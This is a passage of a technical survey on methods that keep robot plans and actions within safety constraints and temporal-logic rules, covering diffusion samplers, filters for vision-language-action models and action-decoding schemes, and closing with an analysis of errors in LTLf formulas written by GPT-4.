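The constant κ sets the strength of the condition, and δ is a small safety margin. The plan starts as noise, so some positions begin inside the obstacle, where $b$ is negative. For these positions, the condition requires $b$ to rise so that the gap between $b$ and δ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa n}$ over $n$ denoising steps.

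For an elliptical obstacle, Xiao and colleagues use a barrier function that is −1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. In their maze tests, κ is 1 and δ is 0.01, so the gap is at most 1.01 at the start. After five steps it is at most $1.01\,e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, which is smaller than δ, so the position must be outside the obstacle. In practice, they found they needed at least three steps. To save time, they sometimes applied the constraint only during the last ten steps of sampling.

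They prove finite-time diffusion invariance, which means that from some denoising step onward, every position in the plan stays allowed until sampling ends. The proof assumes that the barrier function is known and differentiable, and that denoising steps are small enough to treat the process as continuous. The quadratic program must also have a solution each time. It has none at the exact centre of the ellipse, where the gradient of $b$ is zero and so no velocity satisfies the condition. Random noise will almost never put a position exactly there, but a position nearby needs a very high velocity.

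The proof covers only the planned positions. Xiao and colleagues recommend a separate controller with its own barrier functions for the motion between those positions. The proof also doesn't include a model of the robot, so a plan can satisfy the constraints and still be impossible for the robot to follow.

### Positions trapped at an obstacle

A plan might run straight through the centre of a round column with a radius of 1 metre, with two consecutive positions 10 centimetres on either side of the centre. The barrier condition pushes each position outward to the edge, so they end up on opposite sides of the column, 2 metres apart. Denoising pulls them back towards each other, but the constraint holds them at the edge.

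Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and it probably explains SafeDiffuser's discontinuous plans in LTLDoG's maze tests. They propose two variants to reduce the problem by letting positions cross the obstacle while the plan is still noisy. The relaxed variant penalizes violations but allows them until the last ten denoising steps, when the constraint becomes strict. The time-varying variant starts with a tiny obstacle and enlarges it during denoising.

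The table gives results from 100 runs in a maze with two added obstacles. The lowest barrier value is the worst across all runs, and a higher score means the agent spent more time at the goal.

| Planner | Lowest barrier value | Score | Runs with a trapped position | Time per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | −0.983 | 1.598 | – | 0.006 s |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 1.536 | 100% | 0.007 s |
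| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 1.544 | 36% | 0.007 s |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 0.003 | 1.588 | 48% | 0.007 s |

The score fell only slightly. The constraint added little time because Xiao and colleagues used a formula that solves the quadratic program directly for the two most pressing constraints, whereas a general solver took about 0.1 seconds per step. The variants reduced trapping but did not eliminate it.

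The basic version works better when the constraint doesn't require the robot to go around anything. Xiao and colleagues used it to keep simulated walking robots below a low roof, including under a stricter rule that requires more clearance when the robot's head is rising quickly. On a robot arm with joint-angle limits, it increased the average reward from 0.650 to 0.925, perhaps because the limits also prevented collisions.

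### Moving states to the nearest allowed point

Projection is a simpler way to enforce a constraint. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Trajectory-Level Diffusion Models*, Römer, Brunke and colleagues check the plan after every denoising step and move any state inside a forbidden region to the nearest point outside it. They can do the same for actions, such as a drone's thrust commands. Projection doesn't require a differentiable constraint function, only a way to find the nearest allowed point, which is easy for circles and rectangles.

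The method guarantees that every state in the finished plan is allowed, provided that the forbidden regions don't overlap. If two circular regions overlap, the nearest way out of one may lead into the other, and the program does not recheck. The forbidden regions can change between time steps, so the method can also handle moving obstacles if their paths are known.

Römer and colleagues tested projection on a simulated wheeled robot and a simulated drone. Each robot generated 16 two-second plans at a time, took one action from the best plan and then planned again. With ten fixed and four moving obstacles, the wheeled robot reached its goal in 89% of runs and the drone in 63%. Without obstacles, the rates were 99% and 90%. Projection improved on plain Diffuser, but its guarantee for each plan did not extend to whole runs. Projection may change a planned state to one the robot cannot reach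 in time.

### Constraining the average

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, avoid solving an optimisation problem at every denoising step. They treat denoising as Langevin sampling, in which each step moves the sample along the gradient of its log-probability and adds noise. Let $g(\tau)$ be positive when a plan violates the constraint. Their primal-dual method then repeats two updates:

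$$\tau^{i-1} = \tau^i + \frac{\beta_i}{2}\Big(\nabla \log p_i(\tau^i) - \lambda_i \nabla g(\tau^i)\Big) + \sqrt{\beta_i}\,\varepsilon$$

$$\lambda_{i-1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\, \mathbb{E}[g(\tau^i)]\big)$$

The first update resembles guidance, with $\lambda_i$ as its strength. The second raises $\lambda_i$ while the plans violate the constraint on average and lowers it once they don't, at a rate set by the constant η, so nobody has to find the right strength in advance. A related version, the augmented Lagrangian method, also penalizes the square of the violation.

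The constraint applies to the average over plans, $\mathbb{E}[g(\tau)] \le 0$, so safe plans can compensate for unsafe ones. If half of the plans clear an obstacle by 0.3 metres and half go 0.3 metres into it, the average is zero and the constraint holds. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing $g$ with $\max(0, g)$ would require every plan to be safe. When the constraint must be differentiable, they suggest $g/(1+e^{-g})$ as a smooth approximation, but the approximation is negative for safe plans and so allows the same compensation. The constraint would still hold if 40% of the plans went 0.3 metres into the obstacle and the rest cleared it by 0.3 metres.

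Under certain conditions, the primal-dual updates provably converge to a local solution as the number of steps goes to infinity. A real sampler runs a limited number of steps, so it can leave small violations. In the larger of two mazes, the total violation was 12.4 for Diffuser, 0.069 for the primal-dual method, 0.033 for the augmented Lagrangian method and zero for both SafeDiffuser and projection. The primal-dual method took 2.8 milliseconds per denoising step, compared with 8.3 for projection and 222 for SafeDiffuser with a general solver.

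For tests on moving robots, Zhang and colleagues also used a barrier condition in the robot's own time:

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s_t)$$

With α = 0.25, for example, the robot may lose at most a quarter of its remaining clearance in one step. A separate inverse dynamics network infers the action that leads from one planned state to the next. The robot executes one action, then replans.

When a simulated swimming robot had to limit a joint's speed, SafeDiffuser and projection produced plans with no violations, but violations during execution averaged 0.65 and 0.61. The two new methods, primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian, had small violations in their plans but almost none during execution, at 0.02 and 0.00. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plans from the new methods stay closer to the expert data, where the inverse dynamics model is more reliable. Results were similar when a ball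 had to avoid another moving ball, with violation rates of 21.9% for SafeDiffuser, 25.8% for projection and about 2% for the two new methods.

### Why constraining noise distorts the plan

Enforcing a constraint throughout denoising can push plans away from the training data. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) argue in *DiRecT* that the noisy intermediate plans do not have to be safe because the robot never executes them, so the constraint should apply only to the final plan.

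Enforcing a constraint on noisy positions can distort safe plans and miss unsafe ones, because the forward process multiplies clean positions by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$ before adding noise. Suppose a map runs from −1 to 1, a forbidden strip covers 0.3 to 0.5, and this factor is 0.5. A clean position of 0.8 is safe, but its noisy versions are centred on 0.4, inside the strip. If the sampler moves such a position from 0.4 to 0.5, it now looks like a noisy version of 1.0, at the edge of the map. The constraint also misses a forbidden clean position of 0.4, because its noisy versions are centred on 0.2, which is allowed.

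SafeDiffuser's relaxed and time-varying variants reduce this distortion by weakening the constraint early on. Two later samplers change what the constraint applies to.

### SafeFlowMatcher: predict first, then correct

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, generate a complete plan without the constraint and correct it afterwards. Their generator uses flow matching, so it can often get a rough plan from noise in a single step. The correction phase starts from this plan and runs the flow again from time 0 to time 1. The learned velocity gradually fades to zero, and a quadratic program adjusts it at each step so that every position satisfies

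$$\nabla b(s_t) \cdot u_t + \kappa\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(b(s_t)-\delta\big)\, \big|b(s_t) - \delta\big|^{\rho} \ge 0$$

with ρ between 0 and 1. SafeDiffuser's condition only makes the gap to δ shrink exponentially, but this exponent closes it completely in finite time. As in the relaxed variant of SafeDiffuser, the program can permit violations at first, until a time $t_w$. Yang and colleagues prove that a position with barrier value $b < \delta$ at that time becomes safe no later than

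$$t_w + \frac{(\delta - b)^{1-\rho}}{\kappa(1-\rho)}$$

and then remains safe. This is useful only if the result is below 1, when the correction ends. With the settings that Yang and colleagues list for their main maze test ($t_w = 0.99$, δ = 0.01, κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9), a position on the edge of an obstacle at $t_w$ gives a bound of about 13.6. Unless their software measures time on a different scale, the theorem does not guarantee that these plans are safe. All 100 plans in the test were safe anyway.

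None of those plans had a trap, compared with 69% to 100% for the three versions of SafeDiffuser. Yang and colleagues count any large gap between positions as a trap, whereas Xiao and colleagues count only gaps at the edge of an obstacle. SafeFlowMatcher's average score was 1.632, compared with 1.435 to 1.506 for SafeDiffuser. When Yang and colleagues applied the basic constraint to the same flow-matching model from the start, without a prediction phase, every plan had a trap and the score fell to 1.138, so the order of the two phases matters more than the choice of generator.

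The time-varying version of SafeDiffuser also showed slight violations in the test. This may be because, in Xiao and colleagues' settings, the growing obstacle reaches only 99.3% of its final barrier threshold by the last step.

SafeFlowMatcher can also be much faster than SafeDiffuser, generating a safe plan in 0.023 seconds with four correction steps, while SafeDiffuser took 1.2 seconds. But one prediction step is not always enough. For stacking blocks with a robot arm, a plan that started from one prediction step failed even after 999 correction steps. Yang and colleagues instead used 600 prediction steps and 400 correction steps.

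### DiRecT: correcting the estimate of the final plan

DiRecT keeps the ordinary denoising process and corrects its forecast of the final plan. Giaretta and colleagues start from an ideal version of the problem, which is to steer the sampler with as little total effort as possible so that the final plan obeys the constraint. Solving this exactly would require planning through all the remaining denoising steps at once. DiRecT instead looks ahead from one step at a time:

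1. It takes an ordinary denoising step.
2. Tweedie's formula gives an estimate $\hat\tau^0$ of the clean plan, as in LTLDoG.
3. A solver finds a plan $\tilde\tau$ in the allowed set that is as close as possible to this estimate. It can also take a preference into account, such as a short path.
4. The program shifts the noisy plan by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\,(\tilde\tau - \hat\tau^0)$.

In the strip example, a noisy position at 0.4 whose clean estimate is 0.8 needs no correction. If the estimate is 0.45, the solver moves the estimate to 0.5, and the noisy position shifts by only 0.025.

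DiRecT returns the solver's plan at the last step, so the final plan satisfies the constraint as long as the solver finds an allowed plan at that step. The same guarantee would hold for a program that generated a plan without constraints and corrected it once at the end. DiRecT also corrects the plan at earlier steps to keep the last correction small. When up to 20 robots had to avoid one another, DiRecT was safer than a single correction at the end.

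Giaretta and colleagues also require consecutive states and actions to fit a linear model of the robot's motion, learned from the training data. This makes it harder for a plan to jump across an obstacle. In the following maze test, each method generated 100 plans, and a tracking controller followed each plan without replanning.

| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
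| Diffuser | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 s |
| Projection | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 46 s |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 149 s |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 487 s |
| Primal-dual | 100% | 17% | 0.27 | 6 s |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 18 s |

Five methods produced only safe plans, but the share of safe runs ranged from 4% to 97%. Giaretta and colleagues found that the other methods often satisfied the constraints with plans that strayed far from the training data and went through the maze walls.

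The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Giaretta and colleagues added the motion model to all of them except plain Diffuser, and SafeDiffuser and projection had to use a general solver, which is one reason they were so slow. In a second maze with narrower gaps, the solver sometimes failed to find an allowed plan within its limit of 200 iterations. DiRecT's runs were still safe 94% of the time, but each plan took 98 seconds. Projection's runs were safe 78% of the time, but its score was only 0.16, so many of its agents probably avoided the obstacles without reaching the goal.

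DiRecT was much faster with short plans. A simulated robot arm had to reach a line while avoiding six pillars and obstacles added after training, and it replanned after every four actions. All 100 runs with DiRecT were safe and successful, and each plan took 0.7 seconds. Gradient guidance, which only favours safe plans, was safe in 88% of runs, compared with 77% for projection and 37% for basic SafeDiffuser. A hard constraint in the sampler therefore doesn't always make the robot safer than guidance does.

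### Which temporal rules fit

All these methods suit "always avoid" because it places the same constraint on every state. They do not suit "eventually *Kitchen*" because the rule does not specify which position the sampler should move. Inpainting has the same difficulty.

Choosing a time solves this. If the dog is to reach the kitchen at step 40, the rule ¬*Passageway* U *Kitchen* becomes a list of ordinary constraints:

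| Robot time steps | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | outside the passageway |
| 40 | inside the kitchen |
| 41 onward | none |

Römer and colleagues' method could enforce this list because it allows different forbidden regions at each step. At step 40, the forbidden region would be everything outside the kitchen.

However, a badly chosen time can make the plan impossible to follow. If the dog needs at least 60 steps to reach the kitchen, projection will still put position 40 there, so the plan satisfies the formula but contains a jump the dog can't make. With an accurate motion model, DiRecT's solver would find no allowed plan, which would at least reveal the problem.

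Using the robustness of the whole formula as the barrier function would avoid choosing a time explicitly, but SafeDiffuser's proof requires a differentiable function. Exact robustness is not differentiable where the critical time step changes, and softened robustness can be positive even when the trajectory violates the formula.

DiRecT could accept a temporal formula in principle, because its allowed set can be any set of complete trajectories. The solver would then have to choose the times as well as the positions at every denoising step where DiRecT applies a correction. Giaretta and colleagues tested it on obstacles, speed limits and collisions between robots.

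A separate program can make the choice before sampling starts, as in Liu and colleagues' timetable search. A robot that replans often could instead use an automaton. While the automaton for the dog's rule is in the *waiting* state, the sampler treats the passageway as forbidden. Once the dog has visited the kitchen, the sampler drops the constraint. This enforces the prohibition without choosing an arrival time, but another part of the system has to send the dog to the kitchen.

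Barrier functions can also include a deadline. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Lindemann and Dimarogonas from 2018 on control barrier functions for STL tasks, and note that barrier functions can change over time. To get the dog into a round kitchen with centre $c$ and a radius of 1 metre by step 40, one could use

$$b_t(s_t) = 1 + 0.25\,(40 - t) - \|s_t - c\|$$

for steps 0 to 40. The dog must be within 11 metres of the centre at step 0, within 6 metres at step 20 and inside the kitchen at step 40. Each step now has its own constraint, which a sampler can enforce. But this is stricter than "eventually *Kitchen* within 40 steps", because a dog that visits the kitchen at step 15 must still be there at step 40. The function also uses straight-line distance, so a dog that has to walk around a wall may break the constraint even if it could reach the kitchen on time.

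## Correcting the actions of vision-language-action models

Retraining a large robot policy for every new rule is expensive, so researchers also correct the policy's actions while the robot works. The usual test case, π0.5, follows verbal instructions well but often knocks over a bottle on its way to a bowl, partly because the benchmark it was fine-tuned on rarely has obstacles in the robot's path. A safety layer can change each action during or after generation.

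### AEGIS: correcting each finished action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places a safety layer called AEGIS between π0.5 and a robot arm. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS then fits the smallest ellipsoid around these points and represents the gripper as a second ellipsoid.

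For each action, a quadratic program finds the closest command that satisfies a control barrier function's condition. The barrier function $h$ measures the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and the obstacle's. An imaginary plane touches the gripper's ellipsoid. If the obstacle's ellipsoid lies entirely on the other side of the plane, the two cannot overlap, and $h$ is the obstacle's distance from the plane. The program also tilts the plane as the arm moves to keep this distance as large as possible.

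The correction takes only 0.36 milliseconds per action, but it starts late. The condition is $\dot h \ge -10h$, with $h$ in metres, so a gripper that approaches an obstacle directly at 0.2 metres per second keeps its full speed until the gap is about 2 centimetres.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Fifty runs of each version give 1,600 in total. π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 18.7% of runs and completed the task in 50.9%. With AEGIS, the rates rose to 77.9% and 68.1%. Avoiding collisions can help with the task because an obstacle that falls over may hide the target.

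In those runs, the gripper could move in any direction but could not rotate. When it could also rotate, AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9% of runs but reduced task success on the longest tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a correction can lift the gripper to heights that were rare in π0.5's training data, and that the policy may then behave erratically and never return to the task.

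### Correcting the whole chunk during generation

π0.5 generates ten actions at a time, which cover half a second at the benchmark's 20 actions per second. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, published in July, use the whole chunk to look ahead. π0.5 turns noise into a chunk in ten flow-matching steps, and their program does the following after each one:

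1. It adds up the velocities in the partly generated chunk to predict the gripper's positions:

$$p_j = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{j} a_k, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 10$$

2. It calculates a barrier value $B_j$ for each position, which is the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin of 1 centimetre.
3. If the barrier condition fails anywhere along the path, a solver finds the smallest correction δ to the ten velocities that restores it:

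$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_j(a+\delta) \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}(a+\delta) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, 10$$

4. It adds δ to the chunk, and the next flow-matching step continues from there.

With γ = 0.9, the gripper may lose up to 90% of its remaining clearance in one time step, so the condition matters mainly when the predicted path comes very close to the obstacle. But the program can detect this half a second in advance, when the gripper still has 10 centimetres to travel at 0.2 metres per second.

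Detecting a violation early allows smaller corrections. Suppose only the tenth position is too close and has to move 3 centimetres to the side. Changing the last action alone would require a sideways jump of 3 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. Every earlier action also shifts the tenth position, so the solver can change each of the ten actions by 3 millimetres instead, which makes the sum of the squared changes a tenth as large.

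The last correction comes after the final flow-matching step, so the finished chunk satisfies the condition whenever the solver succeeds. After the earlier corrections, π0.5 can still adjust the rest of the chunk to fit the detour.

| SafeLIBERO result | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Correction during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, all tasks | 18.7% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Task success, all tasks | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
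| No collision, long tasks | 12.8% | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Task success, long tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 76.8% |

The two safety methods differ most in task success on long tasks. English and colleagues attribute this difference to late corrections that accumulate. A long task brings the arm back to the obstacle several times, and each abrupt correction can take π0.5 further from the situations it was trained on.

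However, the comparison favours the newer method. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues published for a system that located obstacles with cameras, whereas English and colleagues took exact positions from the simulator. The newer method also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped long tasks after 550 steps and all others after 300, but the newer method's runs averaged more than these limits on several tasks, and 581 steps on one. Some of its extra successes may be due to this additional time.

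The test also leaves out a method that corrects the whole chunk once, after it is generated. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting during generation and how much from looking ten actions ahead.

### Why one run in six still ends in a collision

With correction during generation, 17.2% of runs still included a collision. The solver enforces the constraint on a simplified model of the arm, and the real geometry and motion differ from that model. The program knew the obstacle's exact position, so errors in locating it cannot explain the collisions.

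The most obvious gap is that the model contains only the gripper, so the forearm can hit a bottle that the gripper passes safely. English and colleagues had particular trouble with a task in which the obstacle forced the arm's joints to bend far beyond their usual range. The model also assumes that the gripper moves exactly as commanded, and its prediction ignores rotation.

Even the gripper's distance from the obstacle is approximate. The program treats the obstacle as a sphere and the gripper as an ellipsoid with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres. Finding the ellipsoid's closest point to the obstacle is slow, so the program uses the point where a line from the gripper's centre to the obstacle's centre leaves the ellipsoid. This point is never closer to the obstacle than the true closest point, so the program may overestimate the clearance but never underestimate it, as long as the sphere's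 centre is outside the ellipsoid.

For example, suppose the obstacle's centre is 10 centimetres from the gripper's centre along both the 6-centimetre and 12-centimetre axes. The formula gives a distance of 6.6 centimetres from the obstacle's centre to the gripper's surface, but the true distance is 5.9. The error uses up most of the 1-centimetre safety margin.

A real robot also has to find the obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from colliding if one ellipsoid fully encloses the gripper and the other fully encloses the obstacle. Their software can break this condition because it removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre. If some of these points belong to the obstacle, its ellipsoid is too small. The vision-language model may also name the wrong object as the obstacle.

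Several newer filters cover more of the arm. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. Its filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of SafeLIBERO runs, compared with 23.1% for π0.5 alone. This baseline differs from Hu and colleagues' 18.7%, so the 91.2% is not directly comparable with the results in the table.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) represents the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. On a physical arm, they fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3. If the quadratic program has no solution, the filter executes the policy's original action, so it gives no protection in some of the hardest situations.

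Agarwal also reports that the share of simulated runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. The SafeLIBERO table gives the rates of task completion and collision avoidance separately, so for correction during generation the combined share could be anywhere from 64.4% to 81.6%. A run without a recorded collision may still have disturbed other objects, so *WBAG* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if any object that the task doesn't require the robot to touch moves more than a centimetre.

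### Removing actions that would break a temporal rule

These filters only keep the arm clear of objects. For rules about order, researchers have worked mostly with robot policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as "move forward 20 centimetres" or "turn left 30 degrees". At each step, the policy gives every action a probability, and a program can change these probabilities before the policy picks an action.

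The first attempt, *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024), still relied on training a transformer, with the text of an STL formula as an extra input. The model satisfied three formulas in 26%, 75% and 71% of trials, compared with 14%, 41% and 46% for a similar model without the formula. It satisfied formulas less often when they referred to regions that differed from those in training.

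*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) works with pretrained policies. It uses a simple motion model to predict where each action would take the robot, adds that position to the path so far, and evaluates the formula on the result. Because it keeps the path, it can tell, for example, whether the robot has already been to the kitchen. It then changes the policy's logits, the scores that determine the probabilities, in one of two ways.

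Hard decoding sets the logit of every violating action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Robustness decoding keeps all the actions but favours those with a larger margin:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta\, e^{\alpha r_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the action's original logit, $r_i$ is the robustness after that action, and α and β set the strength.

Suppose a robot stands 10 centimetres outside the passageway and has not yet visited the kitchen. The policy assigns a probability of 70% to moving forward, 20% to turning left and 10% to turning right. Moving forward would put the robot 10 centimetres inside the passageway. Hard decoding changes the probabilities to 0%, 67% and 33%. With α = 1 and β = 1, robustness decoding lowers the probability of moving forward only to 66%. Raising β to 10 lowers it to 24%, which is still a considerable risk for a single step.

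Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec on three navigation policies in simulated homes. They compared it with a filter that replaces the policy's chosen action with a default, such as turning on the spot, if the chosen action would break the rule. The table gives results for a rule that, like the weaker version of the robot dog's rule, lets the robot skip both regions. Each cell shows how often the robot obeyed the rule, then how often it completed its task.

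| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.0% / 80.0% | 72.0% / 80.5% | 71.0% / 81.5% |
| Filter after the choice | 100% / 69.0% | 100% / 70.0% | 100% / 67.5% |
| Hard decoding | 100% / 70.5% | 100% / 73.0% | 100% / 72.5% |
| Robustness decoding | 91.0% / 75.0% | 89.0% / 79.5% | 95.0% / 78.0% |

Hard decoding was as safe as the filter and completed slightly more tasks, since the policy could still choose among the remaining actions. With about 200 runs per cell, a gap of a few points could be chance, but hard decoding completed more tasks for all three policies on this rule and on two others, so a real advantage is likely. The perfect rule satisfaction depends on the motion model, though it fell only slightly when Kapoor and colleagues added small random errors to the model.

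SafeDec leaves out rules that contain "eventually". If a robot must reach its charger within 60 steps, driving away from the charger at step 30 does not yet break the rule. A program that checks one step ahead would detect the problem only when the deadline arrives.

### Changing the probabilities as little as possible

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, March 2026) handles such deadlines with a second policy designed only to satisfy the formula. For each action $a$ that the large model might take, the program simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the formula's time runs out. It sets $J(a) = 1$ if the whole trajectory satisfies the formula and $J(a) = 0$ otherwise. A step away from the charger is allowed as long as the second policy could still get the robot there in time.

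The program then looks for the distribution π closest to the large model's distribution $\pi_{\text{FM}}$ that gives enough probability to the allowed actions:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,J(a) \ge \delta$$

The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The user sets δ, the required probability of choosing an allowed action.

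When the constraint is active, setting the derivative of the problem's Lagrangian to zero gives $\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{FM}}(a)\,e^{\mu J(a)}$, where the multiplier μ depends on δ. Since $J$ is either 0 or 1, all the allowed actions grow by the same factor. Yüksel and Aksaray use δ = 1, for which μ goes to infinity and the solution is

$$\pi^*(a) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_{\text{FM}}(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} \pi_{\text{FM}}(b)} & \text{if } a \in S \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

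where $S$ is the set of allowed actions. If moving forward is ruled out in the example above, the probabilities again become 0%, 67% and 33%. Distribution shaping with δ = 1 therefore changes the probabilities exactly as SafeDec's hard decoding does. The difference is in how each method decides which actions to remove.

With δ = 0.9, the same formula would give 10%, 60% and 30%. A lower δ interferes less, but the risk accumulates with each step. If the large model always prefers forbidden actions and δ is 0.99, the chance of taking none in 180 steps is $0.99^{180}$, or about 16%.

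The divergence also shows when a rule will be disruptive. For δ = 1, it equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the large model already gave to the allowed actions. The divergence is 0.1 if $p$ is 90% and 4.6 if $p$ is 1%.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the formula if the simulation matches the robot's real motion exactly and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the starting position. After any allowed action, the second policy has a successful route from the new position, so the first action on that route is also allowed and the set $S$ is never empty. If the large model finishes its task before the formula is satisfied, the second policy takes over and satisfies it. The method also needs a map of the building and the location of every region in the formula.

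In the main test, a simulated robot had to find a laptop. The rule also required it to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, and stay out of the forbidden regions. Yüksel and Aksaray trained the second policy by reinforcement learning, once with a method based on reward shaping and once with TGPO. They ran each combination 200 times. Every run satisfied the rule with correction, and none did without it. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

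| Large model | No correction | Second policy: reward shaping | Second policy: TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The detours lowered performance most for SPOC, which was trained only by imitation. The choice of second policy also mattered, although both options satisfied the rule every time. The program rejects an action if the second policy could not recover from it, even if a better policy could. A weaker second policy may therefore leave the large model fewer actions to choose from.

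The proof predicts perfect scores when the simulator matches the motion model, so these scores don't show how well the method handles a real robot's errors. If such an error leaves no allowed action, the program switches to the second policy without a guarantee that this will work. A new formula may also require training a new second policy, though the large model stays the same.

SafeDec and distribution shaping rely on a short list of actions that a program can check one by one. π0.5's actions are continuous, so it has no such list, and Wang and colleagues had to train it on formulas to create Logic-VLA.

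### Safe actions that make the task impossible

Distribution shaping checks whether the robot can still obey the rule, but not whether it can still complete its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls an action a safe dead end if it causes no immediate harm but leaves the policy unable to finish the task safely. A different policy might still succeed from the same position.

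An adaptation of SafeDec's robustness decoding to simulated household tasks, in which a robot finds, picks up or fetches objects, reduced the safety cost, a measure of harmful contacts and similar events, by 36% to 88%. But task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and runs became 4 to 38 steps shorter on average. Some of the reduction in safety cost may come from robots stopping early, which left them less time to hit anything.

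Nguyen and colleagues' own method changes the policy's action mainly when the policy is about to repeat one that has just failed or caused a collision. It then ranks the alternatives by the policy's preference, their immediate safety and a rough estimate, based on recent events, of whether they will lead to progress. The method reduced the safety cost by only 2% to 58%, but task success stayed within 2.5 points of the uncorrected policy's.

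Simulating the future directly would give a better estimate, but it is slow. In one test, the program could do this at most once per run, with four simulated continuations for each of up to three actions. The share of runs that completed the task with no safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172.

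## Writing a safety norm as a formula

All the methods so far can enforce a formula perfectly while the robot breaks the norm that someone meant it to express. For example, the robot dog's passageway rule is meant to keep the dog away from the people in the passageway until it has dropped its load in the kitchen, but the formula that Feng and colleagues wrote, ¬*Passageway* U *Kitchen*, concerns only where the dog has been. The dog can satisfy the formula by walking through the kitchen without dropping its load, and may then squeeze past the people. It may also do so if it unloads and later picks up something else. The formula □(*Passageway* ⇒ ¬*Loaded*) would express the prohibition better, but the robot would need a way to detect its load.

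### Ten formulas from GPT-4

To find realistic rules for the dog, Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten LTLf formulas about four regions, $p_0$ to $p_3$. Their prompt stated that the regions do not overlap and asked the model to make sure that each formula could be satisfied. They used the first four formulas in their trials. Of the other six, they call three incorrect, note that one can never impose any constraint, and treat two as variations on the first four. In fact, none of the six matches its description:

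| GPT-4's description | Formula | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Visit $p_2$ only after $p_0$ and then $p_1$ | $\Diamond(p_0 \wedge \Diamond p_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond p_2$ | If the robot visits $p_0$ and then $p_1$, it must visit $p_2$ at some time, possibly first |
| Visit two regions before a third | $\Diamond(p_0 \wedge p_1) \Rightarrow \Diamond p_2$ | Nothing, because the robot is never in two regions at once |
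| Visit at least three regions | $\Diamond p_0 \vee \Diamond p_1 \vee \Diamond p_2 \vee \Diamond p_3$ | Visit at least one region |
| Visit $p_3$ last | $\Diamond(p_0 \wedge \Diamond(p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2)) \wedge \Box(\neg p_3\,\mathsf{U}\,(p_0 \wedge \Diamond(p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2)))$ | Something impossible |
| Avoid $p_3$ until all the others have had a visit | $\neg p_3\,\mathsf{U}\,(\Diamond p_0 \wedge \Diamond p_1 \wedge \Diamond p_2)$ | Visit $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with no limits on $p_3$ |
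| Avoid $p_2$ and $p_3$ until after $p_0$ and then $p_1$ | $\neg(p_2 \vee p_3)\,\mathsf{U}\,(p_0 \wedge \Diamond p_1)$ | Avoid $p_2$ and $p_3$ only until $p_0$, and visit $p_1$ later |

The "visit $p_3$ last" formula is impossible to satisfy because "always" applies the "until" at every step, including the last. No steps follow it, so the robot would have to be in $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same time.

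The error in the fifth row is harder to see. Suppose the robot goes straight to the forbidden region $p_3$ and then visits the other three:

| Step | Robot's position | $\Diamond p_0$ | $\Diamond p_1$ | $\Diamond p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open floor | true | true | true |
| 1 | $p_3$ | true | true | true |
| 2 | $p_0$ | true | true | true |
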